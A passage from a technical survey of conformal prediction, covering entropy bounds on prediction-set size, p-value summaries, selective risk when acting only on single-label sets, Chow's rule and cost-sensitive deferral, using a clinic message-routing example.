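Information theory offers a way to relate set size to uncertainty without depending on one example. Its standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. With four departments, the maximum is 2 bits. The entropy of the classifier's probabilities for messages A, B and C is 0.60, 1.51 and 2.00 bits, respectively.

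Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, proved three upper bounds on the average entropy of the true answer given the input. They observed that a conformal set resembles list decoding in communication theory, where the receiver of a garbled signal returns a list of possible messages instead of one. Their simplest bound uses only set sizes. With $K$ labels, $n$ calibration cases and an error level below one half,

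$$H(Y \mid X) \le h(\alpha) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2(K-|\mathcal{C}|) \,\big|\, \text{miss}\big] + \Big(1-\alpha+\tfrac{1}{n+1}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2|\mathcal{C}| \,\big|\, \text{hit}\big]$$

Here $h(\alpha)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α. The formula corresponds to identifying the right answer in two steps. First we learn whether the set contains the answer, which takes $h(\alpha)$ bits. Then we pick it out from the labels in the set or, if it isn't there, from the labels outside the set.

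With α = 0.1 and plenty of calibration data, the clinic's bound is 0.63 bits if every set has one department, 1.47 bits if every set has two and 1.90 bits if every set has three. Small sets therefore prove that the messages leave little doubt about the department. There is no matching lower bound, so large sets don't prove that the messages leave much doubt. For example, the uninformative classifier that gives every department 0.25 produces sets containing all four departments even if every message names the correct one.

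Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, bound size from both sides, but they study how much sets shrink when the model receives more information. They begin with a loss for a set Γ:

$$\ell_\lambda(Y,\Gamma) = |\Gamma| + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}(Y \notin \Gamma)$$

Each label in the set adds 1 to the loss, and leaving out the true label adds $1/\lambda$, where λ is between 0 and 1. Including a label with true probability $p$ lowers the expected loss from a miss by $p/\lambda$, so the set with the lowest expected loss contains every label with a probability of at least λ. With λ = 0.28, this is the clinic's rule.

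If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the expected loss for a message is the size of its set plus the chance of a miss divided by 0.28. That is 1 + 0.10/0.28, or 1.36, for message A and 2 + 0.12/0.28, or 2.43, for message B. Message C's set is empty and always misses, so its expected loss is 1/0.28, or 3.57. The expected loss ranks the three messages correctly, although their set sizes are 1, 2 and 0. Size measures uncertainty here only in combination with the chance of a miss, which the clinic doesn't know for a particular message.

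Zhang and Bates call the lowest achievable average loss the conformal entropy. A label with probability $p$ contributes either 1 or $p/\lambda$ to it, whichever is smaller. Averaging this contribution over all values of λ gives

$$\int_0^1 \min\Big\{1, \frac{p}{\lambda}\Big\}\,d\lambda = p - p\ln p$$

Summed over the labels, this is 1 plus the ordinary entropy, measured in natural units instead of bits. The constant 1 cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another. Let $Z$ be what the model already has, such as the text of a message, and let $X$ be something extra, such as the patient's record. If $I_\lambda$ is the fall in conformal entropy when the model also receives $X$, then

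$$\int_0^1 I_\lambda\,d\lambda = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The right side is the fall in ordinary entropy. This is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

The bound connects these quantities to conformal sets that use the simple probability score. Let Δ be the average reduction in set size when the clinic adds the patient's record. With subscript 1 for the text alone and 2 for the text and record together,

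$$I_{\lambda_2} - D_2 + \frac{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}{\lambda_2} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; I_{\lambda_1} + D_1 + \frac{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}{\lambda_1}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two probability cut-offs that calibration produces, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. The miss rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are both close to α but differ somewhat by chance. If they differ by one percentage point, the bound shifts by 0.04 departments when the cut-off is 0.28, but by a whole label when there are 1,000 labels and the cut-off is 0.01.

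On average over calibration sets, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but more calibration data doesn't reduce the model-error terms. A similar bound for Adaptive Prediction Sets is looser because it depends on the miss rate for each input, which calibration cannot bring close to α.

Zhang and Bates tested the bound on 11 datasets. In the simulated datasets, they knew the true probabilities, and violations became negligible as the sample size grew. In the real datasets, they could not measure the model error and set it to zero, so they treat those results as support rather than proof. With little calibration data, blurred or noisy information sometimes appeared to shrink the sets more than the original information did.

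They also used size reduction to decide which features a model should receive first. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 labels, prediction sets averaged 12.7 labels with this method, compared with 13.8 when Shannon information determined the order. They note that part of this advantage is expected because the criterion directly targets set size.

These results support using average set size to compare sources of information or, with caution, models. They don't show that set size ranks individual cases correctly, which a gate requires. For example, the bound on Δ could hold for the clinic even if message C got a smaller set than message A.

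### What size discards

With $K$ labels, set size takes at most $K+1$ values, so the clinic's gate can distinguish at most five levels of uncertainty among thousands of messages. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* that the conformal p-values contain more information than the count of those above α. At an error level of 0.2, messages A and B both get the set {1}, but department 2's p-value is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, right at the cutoff.

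Several summaries use the p-values directly. One is the second-largest p-value, which shows how close the set is to containing a second label. Another, fuzziness, is the sum of all the p-values except the largest. A third, called nonspecificity, averages the logarithm of the set size over all error levels from 0 to 1. Before computing it, Chau and colleagues set the largest p-value to 1, so that no set is empty. For the clinic's messages, this gives:

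| Message | Size at α = 0.1 | Second-largest p-value | Nonspecificity | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Unlike the other messages, C fits even its best department poorly. Only the largest p-value, called the credibility, measures this, so neither the second-largest p-value nor nonspecificity ranks C as the most uncertain message. Chau and colleagues recognise that their adjustment discards the credibility and suggest reporting it separately.

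They compared these summaries with set size in two kinds of experiment. In selective prediction, they removed the most uncertain images first and averaged accuracy on the rest over removal rates from 0 to 90%. In shift detection, they gave a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, a mixture of familiar and shifted images. They measured the chance that a random shifted image was rated more uncertain than a random familiar one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. All figures are percentages and were computed with the simple probability score.

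| Measure of uncertainty | Selective: CIFAR-100 | Selective: ImageNetV2 | Shift: CIFAR-100 images | Shift: corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecificity | 87.31 | 88.07 | 86.24 | 68.93 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 87.31 | 85.14 | 85.74 | 68.63 |
| One minus the top probability | 87.28 | 86.88 | 85.51 | 68.55 |
| Set size, α = 0.01 | 84.46 | 82.86 | 82.80 | 65.31 |
| Set size, α = 0.05 | 86.06 | 86.45 | 53.87 | 51.64 |
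| Set size, α = 0.10 | 86.08 | 87.06 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

In selective prediction, nonspecificity beat the best of the three set sizes by 0.85 to 1.86 points on the four main datasets. The error level at which set size worked best also varied. On Caltech-101, another set of photographs, the best level was 0.01, and raising it to 0.10 lowered the result from 95.96 to 91.38.

Set size failed more strikingly at detecting shift. At α = 0.10 it did no better than guessing on any of the shifted datasets in the main comparison, with no variation between splits. This would happen if the probability cut-off were above one half, because at most one label could exceed it and every set would contain one label or none. Chau and colleagues had replaced empty sets with the top label, so every image would then have had a set of exactly one label. Without that replacement, the empty sets might have helped detect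 the shift.

The experiments support looking beyond set size more strongly than they support using p-values. Entropy and the top probability, which need no calibration set, performed nearly as well as nonspecificity on most datasets, and the top probability did slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. When Chau and colleagues used the adaptive score, its regularised variant or a third related score, the top probability beat all five of their conformal summaries for selective prediction in every test. A designer who only wants to rank cases may therefore do as well with the model's own probabilities, even if these are inaccurate.

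### Intervals that all have the same width

For numerical answers, the width of the interval corresponds to the size of the set. The clinic's intervals for reply times used the size of the prediction error as the score, and all were 24 minutes wide, extending 12 minutes either side of the prediction. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) states the general result that, with this score, the width is twice the cut-off for every input. A gate that deferred on wide intervals would therefore defer every case or none.

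*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) introduced a score that lets the width vary. The user trains a model to predict two quantiles instead of an average. For a 90% target, these could be the times that 5% and 95% of replies to similar messages fall below. If the predicted quantiles are $\hat{l}(x)$ and $\hat{u}(x)$, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat{l}(x) - y,\; y - \hat{u}(x)\}$$

This is the distance from $y$ to the nearer end of the interval, with a minus sign if $y$ lies inside. Calibration gives a cut-off $\hat{q}$ as usual, and the final interval is

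$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \big[\hat{l}(x) - \hat{q},\; \hat{u}(x) + \hat{q}\big]$$

Suppose the model predicts 30 to 40 minutes for a repeat prescription and 20 to 90 minutes for a complaint, and the cut-off is 3 minutes. The intervals become 27 to 43 and 17 to 93 minutes, so the complaint's interval is almost five times as wide. If the original intervals were too wide, the cut-off would be negative and both would shrink.

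Calibration adds the same constant to every interval, so all differences in width come from the quantile model. If that model has not learned that complaints take unpredictable amounts of time, the intervals for complaints will be too narrow and others too wide, though coverage will still be correct on average. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that more accurate quantiles improve coverage for particular inputs.

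The p-value summaries that helped with labels are useless here. For every message, the prediction-error score gives a p-value of 1 at the predicted time, falling to $1/(n+1)$ in the same steps on either side. Chau and colleagues prove that a summary that depends only on these values, and not on where they occur on the scale, must be the same for all inputs. Under a condition on the range of the scores, this also holds for conformalized quantile regression, even though its intervals differ in width. Users therefore have to measure the interval's width in minutes or whatever unit the answer has.

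### Different causes of the same size

Message B's set, {1, 2}, could contain two departments for several reasons. The message might concern both departments, so that two experienced clerks would disagree about it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. The wording might instead be clear to any clerk but rare in the training data, which is epistemic uncertainty. The set might also contain a second department only because the calibration set is too small to rule it out.

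Depending on the cause, the clinic could redefine the departments, train the classifier on more messages or collect more calibration cases. Chau and colleagues say that their summaries mix all three causes. The size of the set also mixes them.

If size mainly reflected ambiguous labels, it should match disagreement among people. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, using 1,256 images of galaxies with three possible labels. Eight astronomers labelled images, and each image had 4.7 labels on average, counting the original labels. To account for disagreement, Walls and colleagues drew the calibration labels at random from the astronomers' votes. Set size had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the votes and 0.15 with the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, which makes many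 predictions with varying weights.

Some of this weakness may come from the data. Several astronomers said they chose one particular label when an image was unclear, so unanimous votes could hide real doubt. With only three labels, set size could also take only a few values. It was sensitive to the coverage target too, since almost every set was a singleton at 84% coverage but many had two or three labels at 85%. Walls and colleagues report that Hagos and Lundström, using eight models and several datasets, also found at most weak correlations between set size and human disagreement.

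The opposite problem is an input that should cause doubt but doesn't. Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives in the clinic's inbox by mistake, and the classifier gives the four departments probabilities of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The simple score returns {1}, and so do Adaptive Prediction Sets with a cut-off of 0.95. The p-values of the other three departments are as low as 19 calibration messages allow. The credibility is 0.85, higher than message A's. By all these measures, the invoice is the clearest item of the day, although none of the departments handles invoices.

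Walls and colleagues warn that networks typically misclassify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, so a new type of galaxy could go unnoticed. Chau and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't always happen. When their network was given unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, nonspecificity, a measure of uncertainty, was higher for the unfamiliar image than for the familiar one in about six out of seven comparisons. In the rest, it was lower for the unfamiliar image, as it would be for an input like the clinic's invoice.

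## Acting on single-answer sets and deferring the rest

The standard conformal gate acts when the prediction set is a singleton and defers when the set is empty or has several labels:

$$g(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\mathcal{C}(X)| = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the cut-off from its 19 calibration messages, the clinic would route message A to department 1 and pass B and C to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a looser rule, in which the user chooses a maximum set size and the system defers only if the set is empty or exceeds that size. This might suit a clinic that can forward a message to two departments at once.

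### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes the gate as a combination of two rejection rules. An ambiguity rejection occurs when the set has several labels that the model can't tell apart, because classes overlap or training cases were mislabelled. A novelty rejection occurs when the set is empty because no label fits well enough, which happens when an input is rare or the data have changed since training. A clinic could send ambiguous messages to an experienced clerk and novel ones to whoever maintains the classifier.

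Message C doesn't fit this reading. Its set is empty at α = 0.1, so it would count as novel, but the classifier gave the four departments almost equal probabilities, which suggests ambiguity. At α = 0.05, its set contains all four departments, so it would count as ambiguous. The supplier's invoice is novel, but its set contains only one department, so the clinic routes it without a check.

The simple score causes this problem because it uses only the label probabilities, which always add up to 1 and so can't show that an input resembles none of the classes. A different score could measure the distance from the new input to the nearest training case with the candidate label. An invoice would probably be far from every department's messages, and its set would then be empty because the invoice fits no department. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) treats empty sets as a useful feature, whereas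 earlier researchers who estimated label probabilities had tried to avoid them.

### Why 90% coverage is not 90% accuracy

A method that returns all the labels 90% of the time and a single wrong label otherwise has 90% coverage, but a gate that acts only on single-label sets is wrong every time it acts. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, compare this method with a more useful one for two labels, which returns the correct label alone for 80% of images, both labels for 10% and the wrong label alone for 10%. Coverage is again 90%, but the gate now acts on 90% of images and is wrong on one in nine of them.

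The bad case can arise with the simple score if a classifier is confident only when it is wrong. Suppose it gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for 92% of images, and the first label is correct 60% of the time, matching its probability. For the other 8%, it gives 0.99 to a wrong label. At α = 0.1 and with plenty of calibration data, the cut-off score is 0.6, so the prediction sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.4. The first group of images gets both labels, and the second gets a single wrong label. Every action is therefore a mistake, even though coverage is 92%.

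Coverage does limit one kind of error rate. A wrong singleton is always a miss, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the system acts and is wrong}) \le \alpha$$

At α = 0.1, the clinic sends at most 100 of every 1,000 incoming messages to the wrong department on average. If it routes 900 of them, 100 errors would be a fairly low error rate of about 11%. If it routes only 200, up to half of those could go to the wrong department.

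*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that replacing every non-singleton set with an empty one turns any conformal method into a selective classifier. But the coverage criterion still doesn't match the selective one, because every deferral then counts as a miss. "Coverage" becomes the share of all cases that the system handles correctly by itself, so a very cautious gate would score badly.

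In practice, singletons tend to be right more often than other predictions. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and built prediction sets with the adaptive score. Coverage among the singletons was above the overall target. They attribute this to the network being more confident on easier images, and argue that the conformal step adds nothing over acting on the most confident predictions. They found several medical papers that used the gate to raise accuracy, but advise against it because the user can't control the accuracy or number of singletons.

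### The selective risk with two labels

For two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the selective risk in a few lines. A set with both labels can't miss and an empty set always does, so every miss is either an empty set or a wrong singleton. If the sets miss with probability exactly α, then

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}(\text{empty}) + \text{selective risk} \times \mathbb{P}(\text{singleton})$$

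and therefore

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{singleton})}$$

The miss probability is exactly α if the method breaks ties at random. Without random tie-breaking, it may be lower, so the formula gives an upper bound.

Suppose α = 0.05, 1% of sets are empty and 40% are singletons. Of 1,000 cases, 50 are misses on average. Ten of these have empty sets, so the other 40 must be among the 400 singletons. The selective risk is therefore 40/400, or 10%, which is twice the error level the user chose.

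Rearranging the formula shows that the selective risk exceeds α whenever the share of empty sets among the deferred cases is below α. In the example, that share is 10 of 600, or 1.7%. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, warn that the error rate of singletons is almost certain to exceed α, because many two-class problems produce few or no empty sets.

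Their results give an idea of the size of the effect. They report the average set size for random forests on ten two-class datasets, using the simple score. If a dataset produces two-label sets or empty sets but not both, the average size determines the share of singletons, and the formula gives the selective risk. At α = 0.05:

| Dataset | Average set size | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Error rate if the model always answers |
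|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.728 | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Diabetes | 1.548 | 45% | 11% | 24% |
| Credit approval | 1.277 | 72% | 7% | 13% |
| Breast cancer | 0.969 | 97% | 2% | 3% |

Acting only on single-answer sets lowered the error rate on all four datasets, but on the German credit data only about a quarter of cases had such sets, and 18% of those answers were wrong. This error rate among the cases acted on, the selective risk, was below 5% only on the breast cancer data. The model's overall error rate on that data was already below α, so some sets had to be empty.

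With more than two labels, the formula becomes an upper bound. A set with two of the clinic's four departments can also omit the right one, and these misses count toward α but cause no wrong actions. If 2% of sets are empty, 50% are singletons and α = 0.1, the bound is (10 − 2)/50, or 16%. If sets with two or three departments omit the right one for 3% of all messages, the selective risk is (8 − 3)/50, or 10%.

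Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such problems into several two-label ones, each comparing one label with all the rest. García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas (2024), in *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction*, extend the approach to several labels and estimate accuracy or recall for a given deferral rate. They report that their estimates on six datasets were reliable and compared well with those from a classifier's probabilities.

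### Estimating the risk without labels

A user doesn't know the probabilities in the formula but can count empty sets and singletons without knowing a single true label. In a batch of $n$ cases with $e$ empty sets and $s$ singletons, the estimate is

$$\frac{n\alpha - e}{s}$$

The estimate approaches the true selective risk as the batch grows, by the law of large numbers. In a small batch it can be far off, and it is negative if more than $n\alpha$ sets are empty. The p-values give the sets at every error level, so the user can plot the estimate against the deferral rate for many values of α before choosing one.

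Johansson and colleagues use a similar estimate. They rank cases by confidence, which is one minus the second-largest p-value. If $m$ of the $n$ cases have a confidence of at least $\lambda$, the expected number of errors among them is $n(1-\lambda)$, so the estimated error rate is $n(1-\lambda)/m$. They tested this estimate over 100 random splits of each dataset, deferring between 10% and 90% of cases. On the German credit data, the estimates were almost perfect at every deferral rate, while the models' raw probabilities always overstated their accuracy. Probabilities corrected by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, gave reasonably good estimates.

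A more accurate estimate doesn't make the decisions better. At low deferral rates on the same data, the models with Platt scaling were more accurate than the conformal ones.

Both estimates take the number of misses from α instead of observing it, so they fail if the data change. The 1,000 cases gave 10 empty sets, 400 singletons and 590 sets with both labels. If 100 of the ambiguous cases are replaced with new ones that the model gets confidently wrong, there are 500 singletons. The estimated error rate among singletons falls from 10% to 8%, because the number of singletons grows while the assumed number of misses stays the same. In fact, 140 of the 500 are wrong, or 28%.

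The user can make the estimate separately for each group if each has its own cut-off and the user can tell which group a case belongs to. For example, the clinic could count empty sets and singletons among handwritten letters. This doesn't work for the true classes, because nobody knows the true class of an unlabelled case. Linusson and colleagues showed in 2016 that the exact risk for a true class is therefore unavailable, and used a cautious estimate that assumes there are no empty sets.

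### A fixed calibration set

The exact formula applies to a system that receives the true label after every case and adds the case to its calibration data. A gate can't do this for the cases it handles unchecked. Most users also calibrate only once, so an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate for all later cases.

Acting only on single-answer sets magnifies this error. If 40% of sets have a single answer, each percentage point by which the miss rate exceeds α adds 2.5 points to the selective risk, as long as the shares of empty and single-answer sets stay the same. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier papers did not account for the calibration set being fixed, so the formulas in those papers are approximately right only when that set is large.

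Their remedy is to build the sets at a stricter error level:

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate is then at most α, and

$$\text{selective risk} \le \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{singleton})}$$

where the two probabilities refer to the sets built at the stricter level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print $\tilde{\alpha}$ in the numerator as well, but their argument only supports α.

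The correction requires a lot of data. With δ = 0.05 and 500 calibration cases, the square root is 0.055, which is larger than α = 0.05, so no valid $\tilde{\alpha}$ exists. With 1,000 cases, $\tilde{\alpha}$ is 0.011, which would probably make most sets too large to act on. The exact calculation with the Beta distribution is less strict. For α = 0.1 and 999 cases, it moved the cut-off from the 900th score to around the 915th, while this formula moves it to the 939th.

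### Three experiments

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrated the formula on three two-class datasets. For each, they plotted the estimated selective risk against the deferral rate as α varied.

The first, qsar-biodeg, contains 1,055 chemicals, each described by 41 features. They used full conformal prediction with a nearest-neighbour score, starting from 100 training cases and predicting 200 others, and repeated this 100 times. At every error level, at most about 40% of the sets were singletons, so the gate deferred at least about 60% of cases. Some deferral rates occurred at two error levels with different selective risks. In such cases they recommend the lower error level, which has the lower risk.

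The second experiment used a random forest trained on 500 emails from a spam dataset, calibrated on another 500 and tested on 100, with the procedure repeated 1,000 times. Very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only by deferring an unacceptable share of the emails. The third experiment used California housing data and imitated a system in regular use. The training set started with 200 cases and grew by 100 with each batch of new labels, while the calibration set stayed at 300. Across the experiments, the estimates were noisy at high error levels, where many sets were empty and few contained exactly one answer.

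The experiments show which combinations of risk and deferral a particular model can reach. They don't compare the conformal gate with other gates.

### Chow's rule

The oldest rival starts from costs. Let $c_e$ be the cost of an error and $c_d$ the cost of deferring, and assume that the expert is always right (experts who make mistakes raise the cost of deferral). Acting on the top label costs $c_e$ times the chance that it is wrong, so the system should defer when

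$$1 - \max_y \hat{p}(y \mid x) > \frac{c_d}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule. If a misrouted message wastes 40 minutes of staff time and a person takes six minutes to route a message, the clinic should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 15%. It would route message A, whose chance of error is 10%, and defer B and C, whose chances are 52% and 73%.

If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected cost. Some users would rather set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as possible within it. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that both approaches lead to the same class of optimal strategies and gave the relation between the cost of deferral and the target risk.

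The weakness of Chow's rule is that it depends on accurate probabilities. If a person needs only two minutes, the limit falls to 5% and the clinic defers message A. Doubling the classifier's raw scores then raises A's top probability to 0.994, so the clinic routes the message even though the classifier has no new information.

### The conformal gate as a cut on confidence

With two labels and the simple score, the conformal gate is also a cut on the top probability. A label stays in the set if its probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$, and the two probabilities add up to 1. There are two cases:

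- If $\hat{q} \ge 0.5$, the top label is always in the set. The other label is out exactly when the top probability exceeds $\hat{q}$.
- If $\hat{q} < 0.5$, at most one label can be in the set. It is there exactly when its probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

Apart from ties, the gate therefore acts when

$$\max_y \hat{p}(y \mid x) > \max\{\hat{q},\, 1-\hat{q}\}$$

With a cut-off of 0.72, the system acts when the top probability exceeds 0.72. A case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels and goes to a person. With a cut-off of 0.35, the system acts when the top probability is at least 0.65, and the same case goes to a person because its set is empty. The supposedly ambiguous cases, which get both labels, and the supposedly novel ones, which get none, are in both settings the cases closest to 50:50.

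Calibration thus sets the cut but doesn't change which cases the model is most confident about. At any given deferral rate, the conformal gate and a plain confidence threshold act on the same cases and make the same mistakes. The advantage of calibration is that the cut adjusts when the scores are rescaled. With two labels, doubling the raw scores doesn't change the order of the cases, so a recalibrated gate would act on the same ones as before, while Chow's rule would act on more.

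The equivalence also explains how the gate responds to α. As α rises from zero, the cut on the top probability falls. It reaches 0.5 when α is about equal to the model's ordinary error rate, and the gate then acts on everything. Above that level, some sets are empty and the gate defers again. So with this score a user can always find an error level with almost no deferrals. The nearest-neighbour score on the chemicals had no such level, because a chemical can be close to both classes or far from both.

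With more than two labels, the gate and a confidence threshold can disagree. For example, two messages can both have a top probability of 0.60. In the first, almost all of the remaining 0.40 belongs to one other department, so the clinic's cut-off leaves two labels in the set and the gate defers. In the second, three other departments share the 0.40 almost equally, so the set contains only the top label and the gate acts. Chow's rule makes the same decision for both messages, because each has a 40% chance of error.

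When the top label is safely in the set, whether the gate acts depends on the second-highest probability. In selective-prediction tests by Chau and colleagues, using the top probability gave higher average accuracy than using the second-highest on three of four datasets, including Tiny ImageNet (85.3% compared with 83.5%). The second-highest probability did better on Caltech-101 (97.7% compared with 96.7%). These results offer little evidence that counting labels identifies risky cases better than confidence does.

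With $w = 0$, the score that Wang and colleagues designed to produce singletons makes every set either the top label alone or the full list, so the gate is again a threshold on the top probability, for any number of labels. A full set always contains the correct label, so every miss is a wrong action. The 24.9% deferral rate on the ImageNet photographs at 95% coverage therefore implies a selective risk of 0.05/0.751, or about 6.7%.

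Neither the standard gate nor a confidence threshold chosen by hand guarantees a particular selective risk. Angelopoulos and Bates instead choose the confidence threshold so that the selective risk stays below a target with high probability.

### A benchmark with unequal costs

The symmetric cut is poorly suited to problems where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested this on 15 two-class datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. The rare class made up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. On each dataset, they combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of correcting the probabilities and ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs in total. They set the penalty at 10 for missing a rare case and 1 for a false alarm, with a coverage target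 of 90%.

They compared gates with a common cut-off and with separate cut-offs for each class. Another rule, the Bayes threshold, never defers and predicts the rare class whenever that class's probability exceeds 1/11, the point at which the two possible mistakes have equal expected cost. The first three columns below are their averages. Their costs appear to leave out the reviewers, since deferring 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would alone cost 0.36, so the last column adds 0.5 per deferred case.

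| Rule | Coverage of the rare class | Deferred | Reported cost per case | Cost including reviews at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes threshold | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Common cut-off | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.476 |
| Separate cut-offs | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.335 |
| "Cost-controlled" separate cut-offs | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.381 |

The gate with a common cut-off did worse than the Bayes threshold even before counting the cost of reviewing its deferrals. Its sets often left out the rare class, so it cleared cases without deferring them when the Bayes threshold would have flagged them. On the truck-failure data, coverage of the rare class was below 1% with gradient-boosted models. Separate cut-offs raised it to 89.8%.

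The evidence that separate cut-offs save money is much weaker. Singh and colleagues report that at 0.5 per review, their cost-controlled rule cost 0.313 per case, 38.6% less than the 0.510 of the Bayes threshold. But the Bayes threshold never defers, so its cost can't depend on the price of a review, and they give it as 0.340 in their summary of all the runs. Against that figure, the saving would be 8%. If the rule really deferred 71.9% of cases, it would cost more than the Bayes threshold. They also don't explain why it deferred so many more cases than the plain gate with separate cut-offs, even though they appear to describe the two in the same way.

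Their break-even price for a review is the reduction in the cost of errors divided by the deferral rate. Using the averages in the table, this is 0.197/0.383 = 0.51 for separate cut-offs and 0.319/0.719 = 0.44 for the cost-controlled rule. Savings also varied between datasets. With reviews priced at 0.5 each, Singh and colleagues report savings of 13.6% for credit defaults and 65.3% for truck failures.

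The benchmark doesn't compare the conformal gate with Chow's idea applied to the same costs. If $p$ is the probability of the rare class, clearing a case has an expected cost of $10p$, flagging it costs $1-p$ and a review costs 0.5. Expected cost is lowest when cases below 0.05 are cleared, those above 0.5 are flagged and the rest are deferred. Separate cut-offs also place two different cuts on $p$, so they can reproduce this policy. The confidence-based rule in the benchmark had a single cut on the top probability, and Singh and colleagues don't report tuning it to the costs. It did worse than their rule, but this may only show that unequal costs require two cuts.

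Their highest break-even prices also point to a weak comparison. The break-even price of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of missing a rare case rose from 5 to 50. But a false alarm costs only 1, so if a review costs more than that, the system could flag every doubtful case for less. A break-even price above 1 therefore suggests that the Bayes threshold performed badly because the classifiers' probabilities were wrong.

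## Controlling the error rate of the cases acted on

With the singleton gate, the user sets α and finds out later how often the system is wrong when it acts. Several other methods let the user set a tolerable error rate for the cases acted on, then use labelled cases to determine when the system may act.

### A ratio with a random denominator

Let $A$ be 1 if the system acts on a message and 0 if it defers, and let $L$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

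$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[AL]}{\mathbb{E}[A]} = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{acts and errs})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{acts})}$$

The cut-off affects both the number of mistakes and the number of cases acted on, so raising it can increase the selective risk. Suppose the clinic's classifier acts when its top probability exceeds 0.80. Out of 1,000 messages, it routes 600 and gets 30 wrong, a selective risk of 5%. With a cut-off of 0.95, it routes only 200. If 14 of the 30 mistakes had a top probability above 0.95, the selective risk rises to 7%, although the number of mistakes has fallen by more than half.

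Coverage is easier to control than selective risk because every calibration message counts at every cut-off, and loosening the cut-off never removes a correct label from a prediction set. An estimate of selective risk uses only the accepted messages, whose number varies from sample to sample. If a strict cut-off accepts eight calibration messages, one mistake changes the estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

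Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two kinds of risk. Marginal deployment risk is $\mathbb{E}[AL]$, how often the system both acts and errs. It suits a user who wants to limit the total number of mistakes. A limit of 3% allows an average of 30 misrouted messages per 1,000 received, whether the clinic routes 600 of them or 60. Selective deployment risk is the expected share of mistakes among the messages acted on in a batch. It suits a user who wants the system to act only on low-risk cases.

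In very small batches, selective deployment risk is a weaker target than it looks, because a batch with no actions counts as having no mistakes. For a batch of one message, the two risks are identical. In large batches, selective deployment risk approaches the ratio above.

### Limiting how often the system acts and errs

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from misses to other losses. The loss must have an upper limit $B$ and must never rise as the sets grow. For photographs that show several objects, it could be the share of the objects missing from the set. Let λ be a setting for which higher values mean larger sets, and let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration cases. The method chooses

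$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}$$

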